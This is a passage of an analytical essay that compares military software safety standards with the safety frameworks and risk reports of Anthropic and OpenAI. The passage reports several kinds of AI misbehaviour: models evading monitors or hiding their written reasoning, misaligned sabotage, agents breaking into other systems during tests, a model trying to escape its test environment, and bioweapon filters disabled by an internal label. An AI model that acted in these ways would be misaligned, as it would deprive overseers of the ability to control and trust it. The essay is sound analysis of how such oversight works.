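| An engineer approves each change before any pump receives it. | 3 | 2 | Requirements, architecture, design, and in-depth safety tests | Serious |
| The agent installs its own changes. | 2 | 1 | The same, plus analysis of the code | High |
| The agent installs its own changes and can also reprogram both circuits. | 1 | 1 | The same, plus analysis of the code | High |

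The categories fit the agent only roughly, because the department wrote them for software that commands hardware, and the agent affects the pump only through the code it writes. Even so, the required work changes without any change to the model, its training or its test scores.

Category 3 requires several independent protections as well as approval by a person. Without the two circuits, the first arrangement would belong in category 2 at best. An engineer who approves every change without reading it also provides little protection, regardless of what the procedure requires.

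The second and third arrangements have the same index, although the third is clearly more dangerous. They differ in how many barriers would remain if the agent wrote a lethal defect. In the first arrangement, the engineer and two circuits would remain, and the risk would be low. In the second, only the two circuits would remain, and the risk would be medium. In the third, no independent barrier would remain, and the risk would be high.

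At Index 1, engineers must also decide which code to analyse. They can read the changes that the agent writes, but they can't read the learned numbers inside the model in the same way. To let the agent act alone, the manufacturer needs automatic checks on every change, run by something the agent cannot alter. If the manufacturer doesn't trust those checks, someone has to review the changes, and the agent no longer acts alone.

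### How the military has adapted the method to machine learning

Navy safety engineers Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021) met this obstacle in weapons work. In *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*, they concluded that completing all the work for index 1 would probably be impossible for a machine-learning function. Index 1 requires tests that trace how each condition in the code affects each decision, and a trained network has nothing comparable to trace. Until new techniques exist, they recommend either making the possible accident less severe or giving the software less control. For a function that controls dangerous hardware and could contribute to a catastrophe, category 3 is the safest available and should be the goal.

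Nagy and Sivapragasam worked through a fictional system in which two robots deliver hazardous packages and handing one to the wrong person would be catastrophic. Conventional satellite navigation steers each robot for most of the route, and an image-recognition network takes over only near the recipient. This limits the network's control, but the most dangerous decision, who gets the package, still comes in that last stretch. They acknowledge that category 3 is harder to reach with machine learning, because the AI may be the only part of a system that examines the data and acts on it.

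Green (2023), in *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems*, reports that MIL-STD-882E contained no guidance on AI. He quotes the cover letter of a January 2021 draft of the next edition, 882F, which described the existing guidance on machine learning and AI as "woefully lacking". According to the letter, software hazard analysis had for years assumed deterministic software, which gives the same output whenever it receives the same input. The draft's separate criticality index for AI was unfinished. A Department of the Air Force supplement to its safety rules, *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (1 May 2026), still refers to 882E.

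Guidance on AI has developed faster outside the standard than within it. Green describes 14 tasks that Nagy developed for AI, covering requirements, architecture, algorithm design and code, and testing. Developers apply more of these tasks when they need greater confidence. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *Workforce Development*, list a joint working group on AI system safety and a Defense Acquisition University course based partly on "Machine Learning and Level of Rigor System Safety Guidance". Students learn to use a criticality index for AI safety functions and to identify evidence that a programme has completed the AI tasks.

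The Army's Aviation and Missile Command also sorts AI by human control. Mutuel's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* describes a scale that runs from AI that assists a person, through AI that works alongside one, to AI that makes its own decisions. A person can override those decisions at level 3A, but nobody can at level 3B. The command's safety office expected requests to field systems up to level 3A. It had begun revising its software safety regulation to cover AI and had chosen STPA to supplement its older hazard analyses. When the office tried STPA on the Army's future helicopter programmes, it found missing connections between systems. Mutuel nevertheless calls such methods an incomplete solution.

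Testers face the same problem. A presentation from CSIAC (2025), a defence information centre, notes that changes in input too small to detect can alter an AI system's output. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook on testing during development, promotes involving testers early and supplementing physical tests with formal methods, which use mathematics to establish how a system will behave. These methods could reduce the number of trials engineers need. But as Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993, a proof applies to a description of the system and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong.

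### Authority and ability

A capability threshold in a frontier framework works much like the software criticality index. In both methods, someone observes a property of the system, and rules written in advance determine what must happen next, with no need for a probability. The index is based on how much authority people give the software, whereas the threshold is based on the model's ability.

Authority is easier to change than ability. The pump manufacturer can restore the engineer's approval at any time, which returns the index to 2. Ability comes from training and is much harder to remove, so a company that finds a dangerous ability usually adds safeguards around the model.

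A model's abilities, by contrast, stay the same wherever it is deployed. A chatbot that could help someone make a biological weapon might control no hardware, so its control category would be low. The harm would come from a person who chose to follow its instructions, and a capability threshold is meant to catch that case. The pump is the opposite case, because a mediocre coding model well below every capability threshold could still kill a patient if the manufacturer let it install changes unchecked.

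Engineers can't judge a capable agent's authority without knowing its abilities. The second arrangement belongs in category 2 only if the agent cannot reach the circuits that stop the pump. Engineers could settle this for ordinary software by studying the wiring and access permissions, but for a coding agent they would also have to ask whether it could find a password or exploit a flaw to get in. If it could, the arrangement would belong in category 1, even though nobody had given the agent that authority. The manufacturer would need capability tests to choose the control category and would have to recheck it whenever a more capable model replaced the old one.

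## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and its Risk Reports

Anthropic, whose frontier framework is the oldest, no longer ties its decisions to a fixed set of safeguards for each level of ability. Since it rewrote the framework in February 2026, the company has had to publish a Risk Report every few months, in which it estimates the remaining risk and argues that the benefits justify it. This brings Anthropic closer to the military practice of accepting residual risk. But in that rewrite it also dropped its promise to hold back regardless of what its competitors did.

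### Fixed levels and the promise to pause

Versions 1 and 2 of the policy used AI Safety Levels, numbered packages of safeguards against misuse and theft. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a model that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a biological weapon needed the level 3 package. If Anthropic could not show that a model was well below such a threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it. If the level 3 safeguards were not ready, the company could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. Failing that, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until Anthropic's security met the level 3 requirements.

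That burden of proof became harder to meet. One of the thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its version history on 10 February that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do this, but that ruling it out was increasingly difficult and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole scheme with version 3.0.

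Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, gives two reasons for the change. First, a list of controls written years ahead is too rigid, so the company now prefers to describe what a developer should be able to show, such as a "strong argument" that small teams could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. Second, if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its chance to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

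An outsider with enough access could check whether Anthropic had installed the level 3 package, but the strength of an argument depends much more on who is judging it. Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree widely about what counts as good risk assessment, and it would prefer that third parties judge the arguments of all frontier developers. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, says in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

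### Four thresholds, with two sets of measures

Version 3.4 of the policy has four thresholds. For each, Anthropic sets out what it plans to do and what it thinks the whole industry should do. In the third row, a misaligned model is one that acts on aims its developers would object to.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| **Known chemical or biological weapons.** A model could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use one. | Keep protections at least as strong as level 3, including programs that block dangerous answers. | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe. |
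| **Novel chemical or biological weapons.** A model could replace the few experts whom a well-funded team would need. | Extend the same protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on early detection. | Make the same argument for well-funded teams, probably with security near level 4 on a scale from the research institute RAND. |
| **Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings.** People rely heavily on a model that has wide access and some ability to act alone and deceive. | Report on the models' abilities and tendencies, and on how the company monitors them. | Make a strong argument that AI will not commit sabotage that permanently raises the odds of a catastrophe. |
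| **Automated research.** AI could do the work of large, expert research teams or speed it up dramatically. | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical AI development, and improve tests of models and safeguards. | Make strong arguments that cover attackers backed by top states, malicious insiders, and models with dangerous goals. |

The threshold for misaligned AI depends on what a model is authorized to do as well as what it is able to do, while the other three thresholds depend almost entirely on ability. Anthropic could therefore move a model back below the misalignment threshold by taking away access, much as the pump manufacturer could by requiring the engineer's approval again.

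Automated research has the most elaborate definition, and for now Anthropic applies it only to research on AI. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold also counts as crossed if AI progress doubles its earlier pace, if automation is a plausible cause, and if the trend points to further acceleration. Anthropic's example starts from a normal year in which computing power grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient:

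3 × 3 = 9

Two such years of progress in one would be an 81-fold gain:

9 × 9 = 81

In July Anthropic clarified that a steady or slowing pace would not count as a doubling, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic reasoned that other obstacles might keep offsetting AI's contribution. This makes some sense, because the threshold is meant to detect a runaway process. However, AI could take over a large share of the research without triggering this test, provided the research itself was getting harder.

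Anthropic expects, but does not guarantee, that it will meet the industry recommendations for known weapons and misaligned AI. It does not commit to following any of the recommendations unilaterally. The gap between the recommendations and what Anthropic expects to do is widest for automated research, where the recommendation is that a developer should ideally be able to show that not even its own chief executive could misuse the models.

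Anthropic publishes its plans as dated goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and grades its own progress. It calls these goals, not hard commitments. One was to become better at getting around its own biological weapons filters than all the outsiders it pays for doing so. Anthropic reports in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) that it met this goal in October, ahead of a January 2027 target.

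Some promises to delay remain, but they apply only to models that cross the automated research threshold. If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If all its close competitors can make such arguments, it will match their precautions or wait until it can. Neither promise covers a close race in which some competitors are careless. Anthropic says it remains free to pause in that case and would strongly consider doing so.

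### Who approves a Risk Report

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It covers every model the public can use, along with internal models that pose significantly more risk than those in earlier reports. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis. If it judges that an internal model poses significantly more risk, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of that judgement.

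For each threat model, Anthropic must analyse the residual risk in absolute terms and admit when it is significant, even if other companies' models are just as dangerous. It must then give an overall assessment and explain whether the benefits justify the risks.

Internal experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what Anthropic may develop or release. They normally approve the report before informing the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to keep the company to its public mission. If a marginal risk argument plays a major role in the decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must also approve the report.

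External review is required when a report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded is past the automated research threshold and the public version omits information an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. The trust can also demand a review at any time. It approves the reviewers, who cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers have 30 days to comment, so the company may already have made its decision by the time they respond.

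### The August 2026 report

Anthropic published a 186-page Risk Report on 14 August 2026, covering its models as of 15 July. The most capable were Claude Mythos 5 and an internal system called Model 2, which the company had no plans to release.

| Threat model | Anthropic's conclusion | How it expressed likelihood | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI | Low, up from "very low" in February | In words, such as "unlikely" | Tests of models' ability to hide their actions, alignment tests, monitoring of internal use |
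| Automated research | Low, with less confidence than before | No agreed figure | A test on past research problems, the trend in AI progress, interviews |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Low, but not negligible | Ranges of odds for novel weapons | Trials with experts, tests of the filters |

The argument about misalignment has the most formal structure. As Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, sets out, Anthropic breaks each risk into three factors:

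risk = chance the misalignment exists × harm it would cause × share of that harm the safeguards miss

This resembles the sum for the garage door, except that Anthropic fills it in with words. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a severe misalignment that affects most of a model's behaviour and that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". If one did exist, the safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to mitigate the catastrophe. Suppose "somewhat likely" means 60%, so that the safeguards fail 40% of the time, and suppose such a model would certainly attempt a catastrophe. If "very unlikely" means one in 100, the chance of a catastrophe is one in 250:

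1/100 × 40/100 = 1/250

If it means one in 10,000, the chance is one in 25,000:

1/10,000 × 40/100 = 1/25,000

The wording allows either reading. According to Mowshowitz, who would lean towards "medium", Anthropic also does not strictly define "very low", "low" and "medium". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its rating because of recent cybersecurity incidents. The company thought its formal argument probably still supported "very low", so the change came from a general loss of confidence rather than a new value for any of the factors.

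Much of the evidence depends on reading the reasoning that models write out as they work. Anthropic found in tests that its models were poor at reasoning without writing it down and poor at disguising what they were doing. But it found that it had accidentally let this written reasoning influence rewards in 5.1% of training episodes for an earlier model, Mythos Preview, and 2.7% for Mythos 5. A model trained this way may learn to write reasoning that looks good to a grader. Anthropic believes the error made Mythos Preview harder to monitor. The monitoring also has gaps, since a filter that cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185 discarded most of the real alarms in two cases.

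To assess automated research, Anthropic tested whether models could find the causes of problems that its staff had solved. Mythos 5 succeeded on 50.3% of them and Model 2 on 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its researchers would score about 85%. It accepts that AI is speeding up its work, but judged that the pace of progress had not yet doubled.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low but considered it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold. The review drew on a private version of the report and other confidential data. METR's earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February report, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its rating of "very low".

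The disagreement matters because Anthropic's own judgement on this threshold determines whether outside review is required and whether its remaining promises to delay apply. The trust had not asked for a review of the August report, so METR's review went beyond what the policy required. Two weeks after METR published its review, Anthropic announced that it had activated part of the policy, according to a Financial Times story summarised in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

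### The odds of a novel weapon

Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons, so the level 3 protections apply. Anthropic judged that the model fell short of the threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help a well-resourced group.

Novel weapons are also where the August report has the most numbers. As Mowshowitz relays them, Anthropic puts the chance that a given group attempts such a weapon at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that someone then uses or accidentally releases the weapon within a decade at 5% to 20%. For one group, the lowest figures multiply to:

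1/100 × 1/100 × 1/20 = 1/200,000

The highest multiply to:

1/10 × 1/10 × 1/5 = 1/500

Anthropic's overall estimates range from one in 20,000 to one in 50 per decade, which is what ten such groups would produce. The high end is 400 times the low end.

Mowshowitz thinks the estimated odds are too low, particularly for accidental release, which has happened before. He also points out that the factors are connected, because how often attempts succeed depends on how much AI helps, and groups are more likely to try if they expect to succeed. If a better model doubled both the chance of an attempt and its chance of success, the risk would rise fourfold.

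The evidence about the models' abilities comes from a small number of people. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that for a later model, Anthropic's trials may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons.

The evidence about safeguards had a different weakness. Anthropic's filters are supposed to block help with biological weapons, but they did not run on conversations between its models and outside contractors from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A label marking the traffic as internal had switched them off for conversations involving about 50,000 people. Like the garage door sensors that the family mounted on the ceiling, the filters might have passed any test of how well they worked while providing no protection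 in those conversations. Anthropic's main concern was that similar gaps might exist elsewhere. It also retroactively changed its February rating from "very low" to "low".

Anthropic concluded that continuing to develop AI was worth the risk. It cited its safeguards, its support for safety laws, its research on how models behave, and the example it sets by publishing such information. Mowshowitz doubts that any company could judge itself objectively on this question, but he praises the report because Anthropic voluntarily disclosed embarrassing failures.

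### The marginal risk argument

Suppose five companies each offer a model that could help a terrorist make a weapon, and together the models create a one in 100 chance of an attack each year. If one company withdraws its model, the terrorist uses another, and the chance stays at about one in 100. Each company could truthfully report that its model adds almost no risk, so all five would continue offering their models and the risk would never fall.

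Anthropic answers that one company's withdrawal would not reduce the risk either, and might leave the field to less careful developers. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, including how they test safeguards and whether they will hold a model back. On this view, a careful company at the frontier can make the whole field safer.

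The policy puts some checks on this reasoning. If Anthropic thinks the risk from AI across the industry is high and relies partly on a marginal argument, it must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain the benefits of going ahead, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. These duties and the required approval from the board and the trust do not set a level of absolute risk at which the company must stop.

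The argument also depends on competitors being just as dangerous whatever Anthropic did. The August report discusses ways the company speeds them up. They train their models on Claude's answers or use Claude for their own research, and Anthropic's commercial success draws more investment into the field. An estimate of marginal risk would have to include these effects, which are hard to measure.

The presence of careless competitors is a better excuse for some threats than for others. A terrorist refused by one chatbot can turn to another, so misuse of one model can replace misuse of another. But a misaligned model that sabotages Anthropic's own research adds a separate danger, however many misaligned models other companies run, so the excuse is much weaker for that threat.

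Mowshowitz objects more generally to rules that change as models approach them. In May Anthropic narrowed its definition of the novel weapons threshold to models that can replace scarce experts, and in July it revised the definition for automated research. The company says the new definitions better reflect the threats it has in mind. Mowshowitz accepts that a company must sometimes relax a rule, since otherwise it would never dare to write a strict one. But he thinks it should be willing to make real sacrifices to keep a threshold, even one it now considers misguided.

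### The policy and the eight military steps

Anthropic performs a version of every step in the military standard, though several are incomplete.

| Military step | Anthropic's version | What the policy does not require |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Plan | The policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the roadmap | Little is missing |
| 2. Find hazards | Staff choose threat models and explain their criteria | A systematic search of the whole system, including test environments and contractors' tools |
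| 3. Rate them | Staff assess the remaining risk from each threat model | Defined severity categories and probability levels |
| 4. List possible safeguards | Staff describe existing safeguards and discuss how well they work | A record of rejected options, or an estimate of how far each safeguard reduces risk |
| 5. Choose and install safeguards | The company plan and the roadmap goals | An order of preference, or fixed deadlines |
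| 6. Check them | Attempts to break the safeguards, and sometimes outside review | Confirmation that each safeguard is running everywhere it should |
| 7. Accept the risk | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report | Agreement from anyone who represents the people exposed |
| 8. Watch for changes | New reports every three to six months, which must cover changes in safeguards | Little is missing |

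The third step is the weakest, because without defined ratings nobody can say how much worse "low" is than "very low". In the military system, the rating also determines who signs. At Anthropic, the same two people approve the report whether the risk is low or high, unless it relies on a marginal argument, which also involves the board and the trust. If those two people judged a risk to be high but thought the benefits alone justified it, the policy would not require anyone else's approval.

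Military risk acceptance comes before anyone is exposed to the hazard, but Anthropic's full Risk Report may appear months after a release. The Responsible Scaling Officer does approve the release itself. Anthropic now also reviews internal models before staff begin using them, and it first tried Model 2 in a limited setting with tighter controls. Mowshowitz welcomes this but notes that the early review is much shorter than the later one and relies mostly on tests of earlier versions of the model.

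## The frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI still ties its required safeguards to levels of model ability, as Anthropic did until February 2026. OpenAI now has two frameworks. The *Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025), whose second version is dated 15 April 2025, contains the company's own rules, including an instruction to halt development in some cases. The Frontier Governance Framework of 28 May 2026 explains how the company meets new laws in California and the European Union. When it published the newer framework, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

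### Which risks OpenAI tracks

OpenAI tests every major model for a danger only if the danger meets five criteria:

1. It is plausible, meaning that someone can describe how AI would lead to the harm.
2. It is measurable, so that tests of a model's abilities can follow it closely.
3. It is severe enough to kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
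4. It is new, in that nobody could cause the same harm at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021.
5. The harm is immediate, or there is no feasible way to remedy it.

OpenAI formally tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves AI. It also studies five "research categories" that it does not formally track. Four concern models that work alone for long periods, deliberately underperform on tests, copy themselves and gather resources, or undermine their own safeguards, and the fifth is nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI removed political persuasion from the framework and handles it through other policies.

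A system safety engineer would question the second criterion, under which OpenAI asks whether it can measure a danger before deciding to track it. Weapons engineers list a hazard first and rate it afterwards, in words if they have no data. OpenAI treats nuclear weapons as a research category partly because much of the necessary knowledge is classified, so the company cannot fully study the problem. This secrecy explains why the tests are missing, but it does not affect how dangerous a model's help with nuclear weapons would be.

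### High and Critical

Each tracked area has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical if it creates a kind of danger with no ready precedent.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | The model gives people with basic relevant training meaningful help to create a known threat. | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a biological threat through connected equipment without human help. |
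| Cybersecurity | The model removes limits on the scale of attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out novel attacks when given only a general goal. |
| AI self-improvement | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. | The model fully automates AI research. |

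A High model needs strong security during development and, in the two areas where outsiders could misuse it, safeguards before release. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. But the April 2025 framework describes safeguards only for High models. It requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI said at the time that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level.

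One sign of fully automated research would be a research agent better than any human scientist. The other is speed. OpenAI would have to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keep this up for several months. Its example is a generation that takes four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024:

4 × 5 = 20

Anthropic's corresponding threshold is a doubling in the pace of progress. The two companies measure pace differently, but a gradual acceleration would probably reach Anthropic's threshold well before OpenAI's.

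OpenAI must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, so the strength of this commitment depends on what counts as sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, says the new structure is more sensible than the old one, but that the sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance, so the framework commits the company to little. A rule that filters must stop 99 out of 100 skilled attackers would be much easier to fail than a requirement to minimize risk "sufficiently".

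### Two reports and one decision

Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs automated tests on it. OpenAI sets a score for each test in advance, and a model that reaches it may have crossed a threshold. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses and give it the best tools available, because a determined attacker might achieve the same setup. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since someone may later find a better way to draw them out. Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report.

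The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can find that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper study, such as laboratory trials or outside testing.

If the model has crossed a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways this release could lead to severe harm and matches each with safeguards. It must give evidence of how well the safeguards work, assess the residual risk, and state any notable limitations. When staff choose a safeguard, they also choose how to measure it and what result it must achieve. This is closer to the military's hazard tracking record than anything Anthropic's policy requires.

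If the danger is a criminal who wants to automate break-ins, OpenAI could argue that the model will refuse to help, that monitors will catch the criminal in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. If the danger is the model itself, OpenAI could argue that the model cannot act alone, that its values are good, that it follows instructions, that people and other AI systems would stop it, or that it has no connection through which to do harm. OpenAI does not rank these arguments, but a weapons engineer would prefer the last one, because it removes some of the software's control instead of relying on the software to behave well.

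The advisory group makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership makes the final decision on release, accepts any residual risk, and can decide without the group. It also appoints the group's members and chair, usually for a year at a time. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review a decision, and the board can reverse it.

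OpenAI has a risk acceptance authority in the military sense, a role whose holder accepts the remaining risk. Unlike in the military arrangement, the same person decides however large the risk is, and no representative of the people exposed to it has to agree. The board and its committee are the main check, but the framework doesn't require either to approve anything before a release.

### If a rival releases a risky model

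OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in a given risk area if it can rigorously confirm that another company has released a High or Critical model in that area without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must publicly acknowledge the change. Its safeguards must stay more protective than the other company's, and it must share information to support this.

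Say a rival's filters block 60% of dangerous requests and OpenAI's block 95%. OpenAI could consider lowering its own figure to 70%. The share of dangerous requests that get through would rise sixfold:

30% ÷ 5% = 6

OpenAI would still be more protective than its rival, and it could use the marginal risk argument to claim that overall risk had barely changed. If the rival then dropped to 40%, OpenAI could do the same again. The comparison therefore sets no fixed minimum, and the only firm protection is OpenAI's own judgement about overall risk.

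Anthropic's board and trust must approve a Risk Report in which this kind of argument plays a major role, whereas OpenAI's clause requires no additional approval. The public admission is still a real drawback for OpenAI, which could not make the change quietly without breaking its own rule.

OpenAI also considers marginal risk in its ordinary decisions. When its advisory group judges whether safeguards are good enough, it considers, among other factors, the risk that other companies' models already pose. The framework does not require OpenAI to acknowledge this publicly.

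### Severity and probability in the Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to much smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework, which sets its threshold at thousands of deaths. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage or losses, in a single incident. In the military standard, one death is enough for the top severity category.

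The document covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Loss of control means people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. It includes a model taking actions on its own that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person took them.

For every area except manipulation, OpenAI says it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm. This is the military's third step, and neither the Preparedness Framework nor Anthropic's policy requires it so directly. But the document contains no probabilities, defined probability levels or risk matrix, so a reader cannot tell whether OpenAI would accept a one in 100 chance of 50 deaths or only a one in a million chance.

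What it does publish is three tiers for each of the same three areas. OpenAI calls them risk tiers, although they describe what a model can do. For cyberattacks and weapons, tiers 2 and 3 closely follow the High and Critical thresholds. The tiers for loss of control are new:

| Tier | Ability to work | Ability to avoid control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Completes complex tasks reliably, but falls short of expert humans | Deceives only in narrow situations, when heavily prompted |
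| 2 | Roughly matches an expert on long, complex tasks | Reliably evades many kinds of test, including monitoring of its written reasoning |
| 3 | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods | Hides so well that monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out an escape from human control |

OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except those for self-improvement risks. It has no tiers for manipulation, where it thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

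If the residual risk is too high, OpenAI does not deploy the model until further safeguards have reduced it to an acceptable level. If the risk is acceptable, the company records why, including the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. For example, if the company relied on monitoring a model's reasoning, it could write that the justification would fail if models learned to hide their reasoning. This is one of the better ideas in any of the frameworks because it gives staff a reason to reopen a decision, much as a weapons programme must return to the responsible official when a risk proves higher than expected.

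However, OpenAI does not define "acceptable" numerically or promise to publish the full justification. The document refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for the approval of releases. According to the document, the board of OpenAI's Irish company oversees these risks for European purposes.

The company also applies a safety margin. In the past, when it could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, it treated the model as having crossed it. The first such case at the Critical level arose in August 2026.

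### GPT-6 Astra, from test result to release

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in an unreleased model called Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before. On 1 September it announced that Astra met the Critical threshold, and two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

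OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in the model's training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra found two previously unreported flaws and used them in an attack.

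Experts then had the model attack a browser and an operating system, both well defended. Astra built an attack that escaped the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's account to complete control.

The Critical definition refers to "many" well-defended critical systems, but the announcement describes only a few. OpenAI therefore had to use its judgement, and it leaned towards caution. Later evidence supports the finding. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that a British government institute tested whether AI could mount novel attacks on a well-defended corporate network. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 tests before an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed all of them.

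OpenAI's actions are harder to match with the instruction to halt development. In August it introduced stricter controls, including isolated test environments and monitoring of everything Astra did as an agent. It paused activities that did not yet meet them and let others continue. Separately, OpenAI had paused some frontier training for two weeks after its agents broke into another company's systems during a test. It held back some larger training runs for future versions of Astra longer than that, and restarted a large one on 28 August.

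This partial pause is consistent with the framework only if the new controls met a Critical standard, and the framework leaves that judgement to OpenAI. The September announcement requires the safeguards to robustly prevent attackers from using Astra against well-defended systems, and to quickly detect and contain harmful actions by the model. It does not set a maximum acceptable failure rate for either requirement.

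Still, the rule led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while its competitors were releasing strong models. It also led the company to restrict the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers at first.

The evidence on safeguards was mixed. In tests where attackers tried to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates are for the models alone, without the separate filters OpenAI also runs. OpenAI also gave models extremely hard tasks to see whether they would try to break into the surrounding systems instead. Sol tried in 56% of cases and Astra in none.

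OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, also reports that one safeguard had become weaker. Astra could control its written reasoning better than Sol and was less likely to reveal incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI notes that it saw this mostly when testers asked for it, and that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks. These findings are reassuring about Astra's ordinary behaviour, but less so about the case the monitors exist to catch, a model that behaves well because it recognises a test.

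Six days after the release, OpenAI amended the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's detailed safety document, to add that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

OpenAI's announcements allow an outsider to follow the decision this far:

| Stage | What OpenAI announced | What the announcements leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Test result | Scores, and descriptions of the attacks Astra built | The score that would have counted as Critical |
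| Threshold finding | Critical "cannot be ruled out" in August, then met in September | Who made the finding |
| Safeguards | The main controls and several test results | How well all the controls work together, as a single figure |
| Residual risk | A belief that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Any probability of severe harm |
| Approval | The release itself | The advisory group's recommendation, and the name of the person who accepted the risk |

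Under the framework, the advisory group should have reviewed both reports, and the chief executive or a delegate should have accepted the residual risk. This probably happened, but neither the announcement of 1 September nor the safety overview mentions it, and the overview at the start of the system card gives no probability of severe harm. In a weapons programme, the public might not see the signed risk acceptance, but the government would have to keep it on file with the evidence the official relied on.

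### Eleven weeks later

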